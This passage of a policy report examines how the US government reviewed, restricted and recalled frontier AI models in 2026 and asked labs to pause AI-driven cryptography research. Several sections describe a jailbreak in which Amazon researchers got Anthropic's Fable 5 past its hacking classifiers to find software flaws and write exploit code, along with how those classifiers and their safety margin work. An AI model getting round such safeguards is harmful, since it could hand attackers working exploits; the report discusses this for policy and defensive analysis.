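- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is broader than the executive order, applying to training and covering biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But federal testers have no role in any of its four layers, and it creates no regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting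 responsibility" for safety.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members too. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to GovExec, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Clayton is preparing the president's advice on AI while also overseeing the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which tests the models.

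The civilian testing centre has lost influence over the same months. In June the White House ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A month later the Associated Press found that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, in a story PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026). According to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre also had no permanent leader.

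A practical argument for the change is that, with several offices sharing the review, testers close to the decision-makers may find it easier to get their attention. But the centre had been the government's main source of public evidence about frontier models. Its staff now work for people with a political stake in what they find, and outsiders can no longer check the results.

### The report of rejected models

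On 6 December, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), he compares this to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration asked labs to pause some work related to breaking encryption.

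VandeHei writes that he gathered his information during a week in Washington and San Francisco. He cites no source for the sentence about rejected models, not even an unnamed official, and he does not name the models or give dates or reasons. "Pulled back" might include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic publicly withdrew in June. If so, part of the claim was already public.

If officials "rejected" a model, that would be new, because neither the order nor any published account of the framework gives them that power. VandeHei has good access to senior people, and he approves of how the government and the labs have worked together, so he does not seem to be exaggerating to create a scandal. The report is believable, but it needs a second source and at least one named model before anyone relies heavily on it.

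### Is the review really voluntary?

In August, two months before his Lawfare article, Adam Conner made the fullest case that government review amounts to licensing, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he is vice president for technology policy. Conner argues that several steps together created the system, though no single one did. First came the export-control letter to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. In Conner's view, what happened to Anthropic now serves as a threat to every other lab.

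People with quite different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of soft compliance. She said a company cannot realistically refuse if the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

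The administration can point to section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Officials also sent the letter to Anthropic before the framework existed, so the letter cannot have been a penalty for skipping the review. It is therefore possible that the order compels nobody while Commerce can still force a model off the market under export law.

Under an ordinary licensing system, companies must apply for permission, officials can refuse it, and selling without it is penalized. The United States does not require AI companies to apply, but OpenAI did wait for an approval, and if VandeHei is right, officials have refused some models outright. The export letter was in practice a penalty, since it took two products off the market.

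"Voluntary in name only" seems a fair description of the review for Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably for Google. It is an exaggeration for the rest of the industry, because the framework does not apply to open-weight models or to weaker closed ones. The administration could rebut the charge by naming a leading lab that declined the review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no consequences. It has not publicly named one.

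Some critics want the review to be compulsory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but was wrong to leave participation optional. Anthropic has also called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, according to 高. A licensing law would normally include published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. The leading labs currently carry much of the burden of a licence without any of those protections.

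### Should the benchmark stay secret?

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. If the test questions became public, they would end up in labs' training data, and the scores would become much less informative. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it while keeping most of its ability. And if some tests use unpatched software flaws, publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers.

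These reasons are much weaker for the framework, because an attacker gains little from learning how long a review lasts or how a hospital can become a trusted partner.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. Such an error could hold back a harmless product or clear a dangerous one.

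The NSA also has its own interest in the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous to the public but also useful for the NSA's work. This is a good reason to have someone else check the agency's judgments, though it does not show that they are unfair.

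Liu's proposal would keep the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the labs whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Liu concedes that the extra assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

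A weakness of the proposal is that the centres would be independent of the AI companies but depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors in the benchmark, but would be less likely to challenge the NSA if it held a model back for its own convenience.

### What Congress and the courts can see

The order is public, but it does not include the definition of a covered frontier model or any new money for the testing. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria it uses to assess models and the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic, according to 高. They complained that companies were getting shifting, improvised instructions instead of clear rules. Congressional committees can hold hearings, demand documents and receive classified briefings, but a minority party usually can't compel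 any of this alone.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to take over model reviews. She co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and argues that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A civilian agency would still have to keep some test results secret, but it could publish its procedures and answer questions about them in public.

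Courts have even fewer grounds for reviewing the order. When an agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result if somebody sues. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass that process. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Presidents routinely include this wording, and it does not prevent lawsuits based on the Constitution or a statute. But a company that agreed to a delay would struggle to show that the government had forced it. An export-control letter is easier to challenge because it is a formal legal command.

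Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to create that power by law, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. He worries about favouritism, and gives hypothetical examples in which a president holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's, or gives one political party early access before an election. If this happened under the present system, the public would probably not find out unless the company complained, and a lab that expects to submit its next model to the same officials has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

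## When the government decided who could use a model

In June and July 2026, the US government kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from most people who wanted to use them. Officials had not yet finished the August review framework, so they negotiated the terms with the companies as they went along.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused a wide range of hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

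Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He now required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, carried by News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave the company no time to prepare.

The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States, but the company couldn't tell which users were American. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. An email address or a credit card doesn't reveal anyone's citizenship, and one business account can cover hundreds of employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in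 real-time". Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day and left its older models running.

The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people it had to cut off, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later. While these employees were legally barred from using the model, Anthropic was building a new safeguard for it.

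### Why officials acted

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. In talks with Anthropic, officials raised a different problem, a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies had given similar warnings, and that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

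A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals can use the same prompts as foreign ones. It fits the concern about foreign partners much better. In practice, the ban led to a full recall, which would also address a jailbreak. It is unclear whether officials intended that when they wrote the letter.

The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so that a user who got past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got no further than this margin. They essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic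 tested, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Associated Press story in AsiaOne. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details to counter this.

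Officials have a reasonable defence for the first few days. They had a report of a bypass in a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier to hundreds of millions of people, and they may not have wanted to take the company's word that the bypass was harmless. That defence weakens over time, because testing whether an older model can do the same thing should not take weeks.

Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling a model for each narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry, because it thinks no developer can currently make a model that nobody can jailbreak. The company accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, provided they act under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

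It later proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first but might score higher on the third, as it does not seem to have required much skill.

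Four members of Congress, two from each party, also wrote a letter asking for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk behind the decision and whether Commerce had followed the usual consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

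### Mythos 5 comes back first

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again and allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. They included government agencies and, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026), many Fortune 500 companies. The approved organisations could also let their foreign employees use the model.

The list was an annex to the letter. Many of the names on it came from Project Glasswing, and companies not on it still needed a licence, according to Hiru News. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

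Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in this letter, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first. This order looks backwards in terms of risk, but it was easier to administer because Mythos 5 had a limited number of institutional users whom officials could check by name, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

### OpenAI's short list

GPT-5.6 launched on the day of that second letter. The day before, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

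Axios's source said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's own results partly support this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit without assembling a complete attack on its own. OpenAI placed it below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Some of the caution was still OpenAI's own. The company said it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks can't capture every possible use.

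The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, went to the same short list. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on public sale, so the security case for holding Terra back looks weak, although OpenAI also says all three new models had improved at hacking tasks. It is unclear whether officials asked for all three models to be restricted or OpenAI chose to launch them together.

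Accounts differ on who picked the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just sent officials a list for their information. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. Axios's source also spoke of government-approved partners, so it is more likely that officials had a veto than that they were only kept informed.

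OpenAI had received no legal order. According to Axios's source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost two products, so that loss may not explain why OpenAI gave way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

It took roughly that long. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

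Some of the president's allies disliked the whole approach. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks recalls that Trump promised to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warns that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce withdrew the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, techpartner.news reports in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

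Anthropic went further in its own list of commitments. It offered officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers and a large amount of computing power for their research.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This made the product slightly more awkward for paying customers, even though, according to Anthropic's evidence, much weaker models would also do what the classifier was meant to block.

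The table counts calendar days from the order or limited launch until access widened.

| Model | Instrument | Who kept access | Days restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export-licence letter | No customers | 19 (12 June to 1 July) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export-licence letter, eased on 26 June | No customers at first, then more than 100 US institutions | 14 for approved institutions, at least 19 for other partners |
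| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | Informal request | About 20 customers | 13 (26 June to 9 July) |

Mythos 5 never became generally available, because Anthropic had always meant it for selected partners. The figure for GPT-5.6 may be too low, since it leaves out any time OpenAI spent waiting before the limited launch.

### The July report and the denial

On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises the report. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The sources said both companies would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists.

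One anonymous source said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had just launched under Executive Order 14409. The official announcement (White House, 2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, decides which are most urgent and sends fixes to the people who need them. It does not mention approving customers for AI models. Officials could have given the programme this second role without announcing it, but so far the claim rests on that one source.

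The White House told CNBC that it does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Quartz (2026) has a fuller version of the denial, in which an official says that decisions on "timing and scope" belong entirely to the companies. (The same article wrongly has Fable 5 still under restriction on 20 July.)

The denial is hard to accept as a description of June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had decided to "permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he attached their names. Four days later, with the export controls gone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to the rest of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. "Coordinating" is a vague word, but a company with full control of its customer list would have little need to coordinate with the government. CNBC's report that this arrangement was becoming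 permanent is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for what happened in June, which includes a signed letter.

### The cost to defenders

Two days after the June order, a group of security executives asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift it. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified doing so. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own restricted launch.

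The argument starts from the fact that attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the company that wants to fix it. If officials withdraw the model, the company loses its best tool, but the attacker may have another.

How much this matters depends on what else the attacker can use. The signatories have a good case for Fable 5, because the abilities in Amazon's report were already available in several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and an attacker who knew this lost nothing when Fable 5 was cut off. The case is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Anthropic had restricted access to it for that reason. The dispute over Mythos 5 is about which defenders should have it, and a short federal list will leave out many people who maintain important software.

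Gold Eagle could make up for some of this. If a large bank with access to Mythos 5 finds a flaw in a common program, the clearinghouse can pass the warning to a small utility that has no access. But the utility would still depend on others to examine the software it uses, and it could not use Mythos 5 to search its own custom code.

A restriction also shuts out people who test the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. Anthropic did not open a programme for researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks until it was bringing the model back.

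Nobody can settle this argument by counting attacks. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and there would be no record of break-ins that were prevented because the model was unavailable, and usually none of flaws that defenders missed for the same reason.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

RUSI thinks the government made a public example of Anthropic, and there is some reason to believe it. The administration put the company on a national-security blacklist earlier in the year, after the dispute over military use. It then sent Anthropic a legal order with a threat of prosecution, but sent OpenAI a request.

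OpenAI's treatment also counts against this reading, because officials held back its model too, for almost as long. A simpler possible explanation for the difference in method is that Fable 5 was already on sale when officials became alarmed and GPT-5.6 was not. Asking a company to delay a release is easier than asking it to withdraw a product. Only two companies can be compared, and they differed in both their relations with Washington and whether their model was on sale, so the comparison can't show how much politics contributed. A third lab with good relations in Washington and a jailbroken model already on the market would be a much better test.

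### Later models

Anthropic's next pair of models was easier to release. Fable 5.1 was generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the same split in June, before any order, so the limit on Mythos 5.1 is not evidence of a new federal restriction. The release is consistent with OpenAI's description of the summer's arrangements as a short-term step.

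The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using. Since August, any request for a delay could come during the unpublished federal review, before customers have the product. For later releases, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, the launch date alone therefore cannot show whether officials had asked for a delay.

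## When research itself is paused or withheld

During the summer, officials kept finished models away from customers. In the autumn, according to several press reports, the National Security Agency asked the leading labs to stop a line of research in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and much of the internet. This research had not yet produced anything to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today, and both are keeping their methods secret.

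### What the labs found

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key while strangers listen in. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that such problems must be hard, and Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky". Cryptographers trust these assumptions mainly because many people have tried to solve the problems and failed.

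A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut that makes the hard direction easier than people thought. Finding one can be serious without being an emergency. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2^128 steps and someone finds one that takes 2^100. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a later improvement cut the attack to 2^80 steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. These figures are only illustrative, because neither company has revealed how large its shortcut is or which algorithms it affects.

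Programmers can't patch this kind of weakness, because the software is working as designed. They have to replace the algorithm. The US standards agency NIST has already approved replacements called post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The companies say these rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Many of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and a shortcut for the problems behind the older algorithms need not help with lattice problems.

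Many people confused the secret findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That work did concern lattices, and it slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' mathematics over the long run. As far as anyone has disclosed, the withheld findings do not affect the new standards.

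### From private talks to public warnings

VandeHei writes that in private talks during the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's civilian testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work.

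The public heard nothing official until 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move on the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

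On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

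The joint statement does not mention a pause. The evidence for one comes from unnamed sources, and the accounts differ:

- VandeHei reports the request but adds that it is unclear whether all the labs complied.
- The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, then to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
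- Two people told Reuters that all three companies had paused. Google's work had come to a standstill in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The wire story appears in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the agency denied wanting to slow technological progress and said it was working with the labs to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. This denial does not settle whether the agency asked for a pause in code-breaking, because it could have done so and still believed that it was not slowing AI in general.

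The government very likely made a request of some kind. Three news organisations reported it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this research proceeds. The extent of the pause is much less certain. Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, when its cryptography research had supposedly been on hold for weeks. The pause may not have covered finished work, or it may have been narrower than the press reports suggest.

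### How a request can work without an order

A lab's own researchers learn of a finding first, and the company decides whom to tell. In this case, the government learned next. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said that his firm had also received a briefing. Most academic cryptographers had to work from the public warnings.

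The companies formally control what they publish, since nobody has reported an order forbidding them, but in practice they share the decision with officials. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is evidence against any suspicion that the agency wanted to keep the findings to itself. But the companies are withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

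Even fewer people know the method itself. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that they are "sworn to secrecy". He writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that if they talked, they would lose access to further information about probably the most important event of their careers. That gives a cryptographer a strong reason to keep quiet, even without a threat of prosecution.

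The companies have their own reasons to cooperate. A lab could probably refuse the NSA without breaking any law, but it would soon be submitting its next model to the same agency. Its executives would also remember that Commerce forced two products off the market in June.

Agreeing to the pause also cost labs little immediate revenue. A few days after the joint statement, Anthropic barred customers from using its Claude models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. It expected the new safeguards to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on Opus, one of its main commercial models. Labs also rely on this cryptography to protect their own systems. A request to stop improving coding ability would meet far more resistance, so the pause is weak evidence that labs would obey an informal request to stop research their customers pay for.

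### Why it is hard to pause one capability

The three agencies traced the problem to frontier models solving some of the most complex open problems in mathematics. A lab that stops cryptography research will probably still want its models to get better at mathematics, and the dangerous ability may come with general improvement, as the hacking skills of Mythos Preview did. The table lists what "pausing cryptography research" could mean.

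| What the lab stops | What it can still do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to break particular algorithms | Train stronger models and study other mathematics | The stronger models may become better at breaking codes anyway |
| Tests of how well its models break codes | Train and release models | Neither the lab nor the government learns what the next model can do |
| Code-breaking by customers | Continue its own research in private | Filters also block harmless mathematics |
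| Training more capable models | Sell the models it already has | This halts most capabilities research |

Anthropic's new safeguards show how hard it is to draw the line, even for customers. Grubbs quotes the company's warning that the safeguards may block "the design of new cryptography" as well as work in number theory and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. They also cover attempts to solve the mathematical problems on which cryptography depends. Mathematicians study some of those problems for their own sake, and a filter cannot reliably detect a user's purpose.

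Altman raised a similar difficulty on the podcast. People designing a new algorithm have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. A complete ban on attack research would therefore stop some of the defensive work that the government wants done faster.

Another drawback of a narrow pause is what Mowshowitz (2026) describes as an overhang in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*. If labs keep training stronger models but stop applying them to cryptography, the gap between the weaknesses the models could find and those already found keeps growing. When somebody resumes the work, several weaknesses might turn up in quick succession. Testing every new model would reveal them earlier, but it would also create more secrets for a spy to steal.

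### Time to repair

The best argument for keeping the method secret is that replacing an algorithm takes years. Engineers have to find every system that uses it, including old equipment that may not accept an update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warnings that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Messages that have already been copied would remain vulnerable after everyone switches to a new algorithm, so keeping the method secret could still protect old diplomatic cables or medical records.

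Secrecy also hurts defenders less here than it usually would. The maintainer of a faulty program needs the details of a flaw to fix it, but a bank that uses an older algorithm can switch to a post-quantum one without knowing how the attack works. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA's guidance lists the encryption methods operators should find and remove. This gives operators somewhere to start without revealing the attack.

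Pausing the research is harder to justify than withholding its results. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work, and China cannot steal a discovery that a lab has not made. But Chinese developers may make the same discoveries on their own. Mowshowitz quotes the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter's estimate that Chinese open-weight models would follow in six to nine months. Mowshowitz thinks it would take closer to a year, and that a pause could gain anything from a few months to two years.

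Even two years would not be enough for most organisations. Otto reports that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. Two years from December 2026 ends before either date. A pause could give Anthropic and OpenAI time to migrate their own systems, but much of the internet would still be exposed if a rival then found the attack. A year's delay could still be worthwhile if organisations used it, and NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

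Withholding the research also causes harm during that time. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes people filling an "information vacuum" with claims that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to switch algorithms without enough planning and testing, and take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, urged people to treat the warnings as a strategic priority and not an emergency. His advice is sensible, but a hospital's technical staff would find it easier to follow if they knew which algorithms to replace first.

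### Who can check the findings?

Before December, Anthropic was fairly open about this kind of work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview and that the company published in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a deliberately reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in ordinary use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

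Publication also let outsiders test the claims. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A subtler speed-up, like the AES result, is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

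Whitehouse's confirmation is therefore valuable, since he is independent of the companies and the US government. But he confirmed only the discovery, and defenders also need to know whether it extends to the replacement algorithms. The companies say it does not. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian notes that NIST seemed to be responding to Anthropic's published lattice research and did not clearly address the private findings. If the companies and agencies have missed a connection, organisations worldwide could spend years moving to algorithms with a related weakness. An independent panel of cryptographers could check for one without publishing the attack, although its members would probably have to accept the same secrecy.

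This is also a bad time to discourage public attacks on the new standards. Green argued in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing and adopting its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each failed attack gives people more reason to trust an algorithm. Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cited in their joint statement, makes the same general case for stress-testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Yet Anthropic's new customer safeguards also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements. They may protect current systems from a few dangerous users but leave weaknesses in the replacements for someone else to find.

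### Two labs, separate discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, each result helps confirm the other, and the attack is probably within reach of any lab with similar models. If they found different ones, there may be several more to find. In either case, secrecy seems unlikely to last very long.

The coincidence is weaker evidence about rivals further behind. Both companies were using unreleased models that are probably among the most capable in the world, so their success does not show that a lab with last year's models could do the same now. Withholding the method could still delay such a lab long enough to be useful. But every competitor learned from the December announcements that there was something to find, which makes the search more worthwhile. Officials could hardly have avoided this, because nobody would hurry to replace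 an algorithm without being told that something was wrong.

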